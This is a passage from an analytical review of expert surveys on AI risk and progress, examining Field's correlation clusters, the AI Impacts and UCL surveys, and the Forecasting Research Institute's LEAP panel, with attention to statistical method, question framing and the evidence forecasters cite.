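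These descriptions come from correlations between statements. For each pair of statements, Field calculated the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together. He selected the five statements with the strongest correlations (4, 5, 6, 7 and 9) and added the preferred timeline. He drew a line between two items wherever r was at least 0.25 and p was below 0.05, meaning that unrelated answers would produce a correlation that large less than one time in twenty. With 111 respondents, any r above about 0.19 has a p below 0.05, so only the 0.25 threshold affects which lines appear. That threshold is low, because at r = 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

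This method groups statements rather than people, so it doesn't show who belongs to each cluster and therefore gives no average answer for each one.

The diagram also can't distinguish two camps from a single scale of concern. Suppose experts differ only in how concerned they are about AI, and that concern varies smoothly, with most people near the middle. Suppose also that the two worried statements each correlate with concern at 0.6, the three sceptical ones at −0.6, and the rest of each answer is noise. The correlation between two statements is then the product of their correlations with concern, which is 0.36 for two statements of the same kind and −0.36 for a sceptical and a worried one. Field's rule would connect statements of the same kind. Taken literally, it would draw no line between the two sets, because −0.36 is less than 0.25. The diagram would therefore show two separate clusters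 of statements even though the experts formed no groups.

The answers are more likely to fall along a single scale because all nine statements came from objections to the same set of arguments. A respondent's general reaction to those arguments should influence most of their answers.

Field's percentages give one direct indication of how sharply people divide. Of his respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. Since these figures add up to 120%, at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements, although one belongs to the agent view and the other to the tool view. The two opinions are compatible because a risk can be exaggerated and still be worth a researcher's concern.

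The spread of the answers is less informative, because a divided group and one centered on the midpoint can have similar standard deviations. On whether future AIs will be tools, the standard deviation was 1.07. It would be 1.0 if half the respondents had chosen 2 and half had chosen 4, and about 1.1 if 40% had chosen the midpoint and the other answers had tapered off evenly on both sides.

### Methods that group people

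To find out whether experts form camps, researchers have to compare each expert's full set of answers with the others'. Three methods are common, each with its own way of setting the number of groups.

Latent class analysis assumes that every respondent belongs to one of a fixed number of hidden classes, and that each class has its own probability of giving each answer. Within a class, the answers to different statements are independent, so the classes have to account for all the correlations. The researcher fits the model with one class, then two, then three. Additional classes always fit the data at least as well, so she needs a penalty for complexity, usually the Bayesian information criterion:

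BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates, n is the number of respondents, and L is the probability of the observed answers under the fitted model. She chooses the number of classes with the lowest BIC. Nine five-point statements require 36 probabilities per class, so a two-class model of Field's data would estimate 73 quantities from 111 people. Reducing each answer to "agree" or "does not agree" would cut this to 19.

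A two-class model can fit the answers better than a one-class model even if experts lie along a continuous scale. The one-class model predicts no correlations between answers, so it fits worse whenever answers are correlated for any reason. The researcher also has to fit a model with a continuous trait, such as level of concern, and check whether the class model fits better.

In k-means clustering, the researcher chooses a number of groups, k, and a computer places k centres among the respondents. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group. This always produces k groups, even when the respondents are evenly spread. One check, the gap statistic, compares how tightly people gather around the centres with how tightly ungrouped random data would, and can indicate that there is only one group.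 Another popular check, the silhouette score, compares each person's distance from her own group with her distance from the nearest other group, so it only works with two or more groups.

Q-methodology asks participants to rank several dozen statements in a grid with a fixed number of places for each level of agreement. The researcher calculates correlations between people instead of between statements, and uses factor analysis to find shared rankings. She keeps a shared ranking if it explains more of the variation than random data would and at least two participants correlate with it significantly. The usual significance threshold is 2.58 divided by the square root of the number of statements. That gives 0.37 for 49 statements but 0.86 for nine, so Field's list is too short for this method. Q studies usually have few participants, chosen for variety, so they can show that a viewpoint exists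 but not how common it is. They would suit research on evidence standards because participants could directly rank claims about evidence, such as that a careful argument can justify a forecast before anybody has observed the danger.

Luye Bao and colleagues used latent profile analysis, a version of latent class analysis for numerical scores, to group 2,352 surveyed AI scientists by how large they think the risks and benefits of AI are. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

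| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists expects both great risks and great benefits. Describing expert opinion therefore requires at least two scales, since dividing experts into worried and unworried would miss this combination. But Bao's groups, like Field's clusters, are based on what people expect from AI, and two members of the same group may have relied on different kinds of evidence.

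### The four readings

Field's survey included an experiment that randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages. In the first, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author, summarises the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong objectives. The second, by Bill Joy, is an older warning mostly about technologies other than AI. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, describes a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, used as a baseline, is a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

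This comes close to the randomised design that could isolate the effect of a single argument. But Field measured agreement rather than probability, so his results can't be converted into likelihood ratios. Many of his respondents had probably already heard the arguments.

After the reading, respondents leaned slightly towards greater concern, but Field did not find a significant effect. They rated Russell's passage the most convincing. Field suggests that people's resistance to such different passages supports the idea that they hold robust and coherent worldviews.

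The test may have been too weak to detect the passages' effects. Only 87 respondents continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. If a person's ratings before and after reading correlate at 0.8, a passage would have to move its readers about 0.6 points further than the baseline article for the difference to be reliably detectable with groups of that size. That is a lot to expect from less than five minutes of reading. Still, the longer debates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also changed few minds, so small effects are at least plausible.

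### Unfamiliarity or a different standard

Field thinks scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. Of respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated.

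The paper's abstract exaggerates how unfamiliar experts were with instrumental convergence by reporting that only 21% "had heard of" it. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the concept fairly well or well. A further 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. The share who had heard of it is therefore 37% plus however many of the 63% recognised the name.

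The association is also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlates with the belief that risks are overstated at r = −0.23, which is too weak to be drawn as a line in Field's network, even ignoring its sign. The seven safety researchers account for some of the association. They averaged 1.29 on the statement about turning AIs off, so none of them can have agreed with it, and presumably they all know what scalable oversight is. Leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%.

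Three explanations could account for the correlation between familiarity with safety research and concern. Learning about the research may make people more concerned, as Field suggests. Concerned people may seek out the research. Or differences in evidence standards may produce both familiarity and concern. An expert who gives theoretical arguments no weight has little reason to read a literature made up largely of them, and she will remain unconcerned until she sees a demonstration. She would appear in Field's data as an unfamiliar sceptic, but explaining the terminology to her would not change her mind.

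If Field's explanation is right, the readings should have moved the people who knew least about the arguments. The effects were small, though the experiment was too weak for this to count for much. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gives better evidence because its sample was larger. Respondents also reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Thinking about the subject isn't the same as knowing the safety literature, but if unfamiliarity were the main source of scepticism, we would expect a larger difference.

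In Field's sample, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the standard theoretical argument for that conclusion. Some respondents must have accepted the conclusion for other reasons or known the argument by another name.

Field acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond to his survey. This would distort his percentages more than his correlations, but it could also affect the correlations if the sceptics who responded were unusually firm in their views.

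### What respondents wrote about evidence

None of Field's nine statements is about evidence. Someone who agrees that AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation may be relying on an argument, a laboratory test or an analogy with animals, in which evolution produced such drives.

He came closest to asking about evidence when he had respondents rate whether they found the "arguments and evidence" in their passage plausible and convincing. Because the question combines the two, a low rating could mean that a respondent found the reasoning poor or wanted data instead.

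An optional question asked what respondents found implausible in the reading, and some answers concerned what counts as evidence. One respondent complained that the passage contained no evidence, only dramatic storytelling. Another objected to naive extrapolation from a set of data points, and wrote that trends "cannot be used to predict the future". Taken literally, this would rule out all trends as evidence, giving each a likelihood ratio of 1. But the same person also argued that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would eventually require impossibly small transistors, and that progress may reach a plateau. These are reasons to expect a particular trend to end, and the respondent may well accept a trend that has no such limit in sight. Field printed a selection of the comments, so they show that some AI experts have such objections, but not how common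 they are.

Interviews show that people who share a view of the risk can disagree about evidence. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts, all at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk. Most would presumably fall into Field's agent cluster. When McLean asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, one of the most common themes was relying too much on overly theoretical argument. Seven interviewees broadly accepted the usual story of a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean warns that his sample isn't representative, in particular because nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organisation that several interviewees criticised. Even so, the interviews are a reason not to infer someone's evidence standard from their worldview cluster.

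### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It ran the latest in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

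| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply | Median probability of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% on the general question |

Sarma and colleagues describe a suspected tendency among forecasters to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, though they note that the data are limited. The AI Impacts respondents have not followed that pattern, since their expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

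The expected arrival date of advanced AI changed most between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, while the median probabilities of extinction barely moved. Researchers may have treated these capability demonstrations as strong evidence about when advanced AI will arrive but weak evidence about whether it will be dangerous. The surveys can't confirm this because AI Impacts sampled different people each time and expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023.

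The later rise in the general question's median from 5% to 10% may also overstate the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can push the median from one round number to the next. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. In 2024, the share across three versions of the question was 51%. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so the mix of respondents may have changed.

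The 2024 mean was 18.3%, much higher than the median, because a minority gave very high probabilities. About a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more. Respondents to a single survey therefore disagree as much as experts in different Field clusters do, and the published summaries don't show why some answered 25% and others 1%.

AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in its surveys, because those companies now publish less. Interviews with company insiders aren't a representative substitute. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a recent interview series by the nonprofit Palisade Research, in which one researcher puts the chance of human extinction at about 50% and another at no less than 10%. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety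 team members are overrepresented.

The news outlet Cybernews ran a more recent survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI, defined as having the abilities of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, already exists, while 52% thought reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. These researchers had access to the same AI systems, so they disagreed partly about what a demonstration of AGI would look like. The sample is too small to draw many conclusions about the wider field.

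### University College London's survey

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, object to asking researchers for predictions. They argue that asking for a probability assumes researchers have privileged knowledge of the future and hides how diverse and uncertain researchers' opinions are. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

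The survey team invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers, offered no payment and analysed 4,260 responses. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, counting only the responses that the team analysed. The corresponding rate for AI Impacts' 2023 survey was about 15%, helped by payments of around $50.

Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, 3.4% were most worried about existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

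The ranking depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam explains that she and her colleagues coded the answers by hand, using subjective judgement. She also points out that the 3% figure leaves out a larger group, 4% of the total, who worried about controlling advanced AI and whom the team placed in a separate "alignment and control" category. Combining the two categories would give up to 7.4% and lift existential risk from sixteenth place to fourth, just ahead of jobs. Similar merging would also raise the figures for other concerns, since nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some form of misuse or overuse.

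Even the combined figure is far below the 51% of AI Impacts respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. The two findings are compatible, because someone can consider extinction 10% likely and still worry most about misinformation, which they think is almost certain. The AI Impacts answers fit this explanation. In 2024, 83% of respondents considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

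The London results come from a question about priorities, so they don't establish what standards of evidence respondents apply. Fake news and job losses are already visible, so the results could reflect a preference for demonstrated harms over theoretical ones. But respondents may have chosen misinformation because they have seen it, because it will affect them sooner or because they feel able to do something about it.

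O'Donovan and colleagues found a pattern similar to Field's. About half of their respondents thought AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who did not think so. Expectations about the technology were correlated with worries about it, but as with Field's clusters, the correlation does not show what evidence led people to those expectations.

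### Do the questions presuppose a view of risk?

Several researchers have criticised the AI Impacts surveys for building a worried outlook into the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the 2023 questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions about extinction did not specify a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

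AI Impacts replies that the questions put off hardly anyone who started the survey. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and half the respondents answered a question about everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. AI Impacts also asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four different ways, and the median answer was 5% or 10% each time.

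These replies deal well with the worry that alarmed researchers flooded the survey. They also partly answer Dietterich's point about assumptions, because three of the four versions refer only to "future AI advances" or a failure to control future systems, and respondents don't have to suppose that machines will surpass people. The replies are less effective against van Erven's objection. The four versions differ in details, such as whether the catastrophe has to happen within 100 years, but in all of them respondents give a probability without being told how the catastrophe would come about. Agreement between the versions therefore can't show whether this shared format affects the answers.

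The format of a question can greatly change the answers. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts discusses, some respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that, to its knowledge, nobody has repeated the result, and that a person who really means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. The second point is a good argument against simple rounding errors as the explanation. But people may also have no settled probability in mind and construct one from whatever comparisons are available. In that case, neither format would measure a stable belief.

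A smaller change in wording also affects the dates experts give. The AI Impacts surveys ask some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and ask others the same about every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. In 2024 they were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and could not say what caused it. Respondents may have interpreted the questions differently, or earlier questions about particular occupations may have made automation seem harder.

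AI Impacts concedes that its respondents' forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable. It argues that they are still worth collecting because policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and because the answers disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. Both points are fair. Dietterich is more interested in the reasoning behind the answers. He doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and notes that AI Impacts doesn't ask them to justify their predictions.

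These surveys can also obscure disagreements about evidence standards. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that no available evidence can justify a probability of extinction from AI. A researcher who agrees with them can give a number she doesn't believe in, skip the question or, like Dietterich, decline the survey. If she gives a low number, her answer looks the same as that of a colleague who has studied the arguments and found them weak. An option such as "I don't think the evidence supports a number" would distinguish the two, and asking what would change her answer would reveal even more.

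Questions without probabilities can have framing problems too. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticises a question that asks panellists to choose between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The question has no option for someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes. A defender of the panel replied that other questions in the survey let people forecast very little progress. If the three scenarios were distorting the answers, panellists who chose one of the faster scenarios should have given noticeably lower forecasts on other questions, and researchers can check whether they did.

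## How much experts on large repeated panels disagree, and the reasons they give

The AI Impacts surveys record what researchers predict but not why. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, also collects rationales and, on many questions, ranges. The ranges let researchers separate disagreement between experts from the uncertainty each expert reports, and the rationales show which evidence panellists cite on each side.

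### Who joined the panel

Murphy and colleagues looked for computer scientists among the most cited AI researchers and people who had written top-rated conference papers, and for economists among people who publish on AI or attend conferences about it. Industry experts had worked on leading AI models or at well-funded AI companies, and policy experts came from institutions such as Brookings and RAND. Of the 339 experts at launch, 12 had appeared in TIME's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI. For comparison, the panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had been especially engaged in the institute's earlier studies.

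Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and panellists can win prizes for accurate forecasts and good rationales. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Panellists wrote 1.7 million words of rationales in those surveys. Experts wrote about 460,000 of them, and the public wrote most of the rest.

Only about 7% of the people on the organisers' lists completed a survey. Respondents were more likely than the people invited to have ties to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk (about 28% versus 14%), and less likely to work at a leading AI lab (8% versus 18%). When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented kinds of respondent, the main results hardly changed.

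Weighting can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded, though. An expert who thinks no evidence supports numerical forecasts about AI has little reason to join a panel that makes them every month, so LEAP probably under-represents people with the strictest evidence standards. But Narayanan, a prominent critic of some AI forecasts who opposes basing policy on extinction probabilities, co-wrote the paper.

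### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

A panel's forecasts can cover a wide range because every expert is unsure, or because confident experts contradict one another. LEAP's researchers separate the two with a standard result in statistics, the law of total variance. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

total variance = mean of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

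Suppose two experts forecast the percentage of working hours that AI will assist. One expects 10, with a standard deviation of 10, and the other expects 40, with a standard deviation of 20. Their variances are 100 and 400, which average 250. Their means average 25, and each lies 15 away from that, so the variance of the means is 15², or 225. The total variance is 475, and disagreement accounts for 225 of it, or 47%.

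Real panellists give percentiles instead of a mean and a standard deviation. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's percentiles, combine the curves into one pooled distribution and split its variance into two parts. Across all questions in the first three waves that asked for ranges, 51% of the variance came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. The table gives some individual results.

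| Forecast | Middle half of the pooled distribution | Share due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| US working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 7.3% to 34.6% | 47% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles, 2030 | 6.9% to 46.2% | 47% |
| Sales of new US drugs from AI-discovered drugs, 2030 | 2.4% to 15.7% | 59% |
| The same, 2040 | 8.4% to 53.8% | 52% |

When the two parts are equal, a typical expert's central forecast is about one of her own standard deviations from the panel's average. Most experts therefore consider the panel's average quite possible, even if they think it is wrong.

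Panellists who are too sure of themselves can raise the share of variance due to disagreement without disagreeing any more than before, because they give narrower individual ranges. This makes the share easy to misread when comparing groups. On driverless vehicles in 2030, disagreement accounts for 66% of the public's variance but only 47% of the experts'. Yet the middle half of the public's central forecasts runs from 5% to 29%, which is narrower than the experts' 10% to 40%. The public's individual ranges were also much narrower, typically about 15 percentage points wide compared with the experts' 27.

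The calculation would also be misleading for rare events. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of probability p has a variance of p(1−p). Suppose half a panel put the chance of extinction at 0.38% and the other half at 3%, the two group figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Their odds would differ eightfold, but disagreement would make up only about 1% of the total variance. The rest would come from the experts' uncertainty about whether extinction will happen.

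### Professions give similar forecasts

A comparison by Murphy and colleagues gives little evidence that experts' forecasts of AI progress differ by profession, though one might expect economists to be sceptical because they study past technologies and AI company employees to be optimistic because they see the newest systems. The comparison covered four professions, in pairs, on 68 forecasts. Of the 408 pairwise comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. An excess of this size is unremarkable because the comparisons reuse the same people many times.

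Each comparison is weak, as the researchers acknowledge, because each profession has only about 70 members or somewhat more. Suppose two professions differed as much as experts and the public did overall, with a random member of one expecting faster progress than a random member of the other about 58% of the time. A single comparison would detect that difference less than half the time. But if every pair of professions differed that much, more than a third of the 408 comparisons should have been significant, and only 8% were. Large, widespread differences are unlikely, then, though economists and industry employees could still differ on a few topics.

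A panellist's profession is therefore a weak guide to her forecasts. It may still indicate what she counts as evidence, because an economist working from growth statistics and a computer scientist working from test scores can arrive at the same forecast.

Superforecasters also mostly agreed with the experts, but usually expected less progress where the two groups differed. Their median forecast was that driverless vehicles would make 8% of trips in 2030, while the experts' was 20%. Drug discovery was the exception, as superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of new-drug sales in 2040 and experts expected 25%.

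### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

Economists can disagree about future growth because they expect different AI systems, or because they expect the same systems to have different effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) designed the survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to separate these two sources of disagreement. They asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. Respondents gave an overall forecast, a probability for each of three scenarios of AI progress by 2030, and a separate forecast assuming each scenario.

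In the slow scenario, AI can do half the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI systems can do, and respondents could assume that regulation or practical difficulties would delay the systems' use.

As a simplified example of how the design works, suppose two economists both expect growth of 2% a year if progress is slow and 4% if it is rapid, but one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other 40%. Their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 2.8%. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 30% chance and still expect 2% growth if progress is slow, but one expects 3% growth if it is rapid and the other 8%. Their overall forecasts are 2.3% and 3.8%, a much larger gap, and better predictions of AI capabilities would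 do little to narrow it.

Karger and colleagues found that expert disagreement about the long-run economy mostly resembles the second pair. This contradicts the view, which they attribute to Cunningham (2025), that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. They also found that differences between the five groups were small compared with those within them.

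The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet the median overall forecast for growth was 2.5% a year, not far above the usual official projections. Even assuming rapid progress, economists expected growth of only 3.5%. Their reasons included historical base rates and the slow spread of earlier general-purpose technologies. An economist who relies on those precedents could see AI pass every test in the rapid scenario and still keep most of her growth forecast. To change it, she would need evidence that AI that outperforms people at most tasks will spread faster than electricity did.

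However, the design may overstate disagreement about effects. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but some of the economic forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who imagine the same AI systems in 2030 can still expect very different systems by 2050, and the calculation would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics.

### What high and low forecasters cite

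For each LEAP question, the researchers compare the rationales behind high and low forecasts and group the arguments by theme. The table shows common arguments from the first two waves.

| Question | Cited by those expecting more change | Cited by those expecting less |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Waymo's service more than doubles every year | Companies have overpromised for years, and each city needs separate work |
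| White-collar jobs | AI suits office work, and technology firms have already laid people off | Workers moved into new roles after earlier upheavals |
| Scientific papers that use AI | The share roughly tripled from 2018 to 2022 | AI is unreliable and hard to interpret, and researchers resist change |
| AI's use of electricity | Companies are spending unprecedented sums on data centres | Chips are becoming more efficient, and AI companies are losing money |

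Panellists who expect more change tend to cite recent growth, and those who expect less tend to cite obstacles or older precedents, but both groups use trends and base rates. Panellists with low forecasts for electricity, for example, rely on a trend in efficiency. The reports use words such as "many" and "several" instead of counts to describe how common each argument was, so readers can't tell how strongly a type of evidence is associated with a high forecast.

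Panellists sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same period. One expert thought that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years. Another thought that progress over the previous three years had been immense and that the next five could bring highly autonomous systems.

### A mathematics prize, a test and a withheld model

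In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced prizes in 2000. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a tenth of the experts gave a chance of about 95% or more and another tenth gave about 10% or less, and the odds at those two thresholds differ by a factor of roughly 170.

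Many high forecasters cited, as strong and concrete evidence, a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Low forecasters mostly didn't mention it or dismissed company announcements in general. One instead cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said AI was very far from contributing anything serious. The weight a forecaster gives the announcement should depend on how often a company would announce such progress if it were not close to a solution. Someone who thinks companies exaggerate constantly should give it a likelihood ratio near 1.

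The two sides also interpreted test results differently. High forecasters cited AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A mathematician on the other side accepted those results but replied that they didn't measure the right ability, because gifted school students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon using known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career.

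Many panellists who gave low forecasts cited the base rate, noting that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Those who gave high forecasts mostly ignored the base rate or argued that AI changes the situation fundamentally. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year, which, if constant, would give about a 45% chance of another by the end of 2040. The median expert's 60% therefore requires AI to speed up mathematics, but a forecast of 10% also needs a reason beyond the base rate, such as a belief that AI will contribute little to the next solution.

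Part of the gap came from how forecasters defined substantial assistance, not from evidence. High forecasters tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while low forecasters noted that the rules required a contribution "likely not producible without AI".

On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, high and low forecasters both appealed to an S-shaped curve, on which scores rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. One high forecaster expected gains to accelerate as scores approached 50%, while low forecasters commonly thought the fastest progress was already over. The best score when the panel answered was 19%. A symmetrical S-curve rises fastest halfway to its ceiling, so if the fastest progress was already over, the ceiling would have to be below 38%. Few panellists can have held that view literally, because three quarters of the experts expected a score of at least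 60% by the end of 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers Wave 9, contains the clearest case of experts drawing opposite conclusions from one event. Panellists forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Anthropic had recently chosen to withhold its Mythos model, and panellists who expected an early restriction took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one argued that governments have less need to act if companies restrain themselves. Neither group disputed the facts or their relevance, but their different causal accounts led them to disagree about whether the event made an early restriction more or less likely.

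### When the panel expects AGI

In Wave 8 (April and May 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

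The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047. These years all assume that agreement comes before 2100. Without that assumption, the median expert's forecasts imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), and the probability would pass 50% in the late 2050s.

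The survey also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. In the first wave, panellists who expected slow progress had often pointed to limits on energy, computing power and training data, or argued that progress would require a different kind of system from today's language models. Forecasters can check those limits every year against figures for power supply and investment. The claim about language models is harder to test early, because its supporters can accept that the models are steadily improving and still expect them to stop short of AGI.

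Forecasts of METR's time horizon show how much panellists trust a trend. This time the question used the 80% horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, instead of the 50% horizon. The last column of the table is calculated from the median forecasts in the two columns before it.

| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
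| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2.4 to 3.2 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7 to 8 years |

To reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the horizon would have to double in about seven months. The experts' medians therefore imply the trend will continue for the rest of the year and then slow to roughly a quarter of its pace. Superforecasters made almost the same forecast for 2026 but expect much less of a slowdown. (METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.) Medians from separate questions need not describe any one person's beliefs, but they suggest the groups disagree more about how far to extend the trend than about the trend itself.

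### How panellists changed their forecasts

Wave 8 also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. The question uses the writer Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among panellists who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap roughly halved.

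Individual answers changed less consistently. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Those who lowered their forecasts may have found the same nine months of AI news disappointing. But people seldom give identical answers when asked the same difficult question twice, and random variation alone would produce similar numbers of large rises and falls. The small excess of rises is better evidence of a general shift than any one panellist's change is of what she counts as evidence.

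### The wording of the progress scenarios

The AGI question is whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which gives LEAP a way to score the answers. A similar question had caused confusion in the first wave. The original report gave the average expert's probability of rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 as 23%. The Effective Altruism Forum contributor titotal pointed out that the question was actually what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description in 2030.

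The two answers can differ a lot. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will choose it if not. She should then expect 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36%, of the panel to choose "rapid". LEAP scores this question by squared error, so answering 36% should also earn her the best score. But a busy panellist may report her own 23% instead. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question, and nobody can now tell how many others did.

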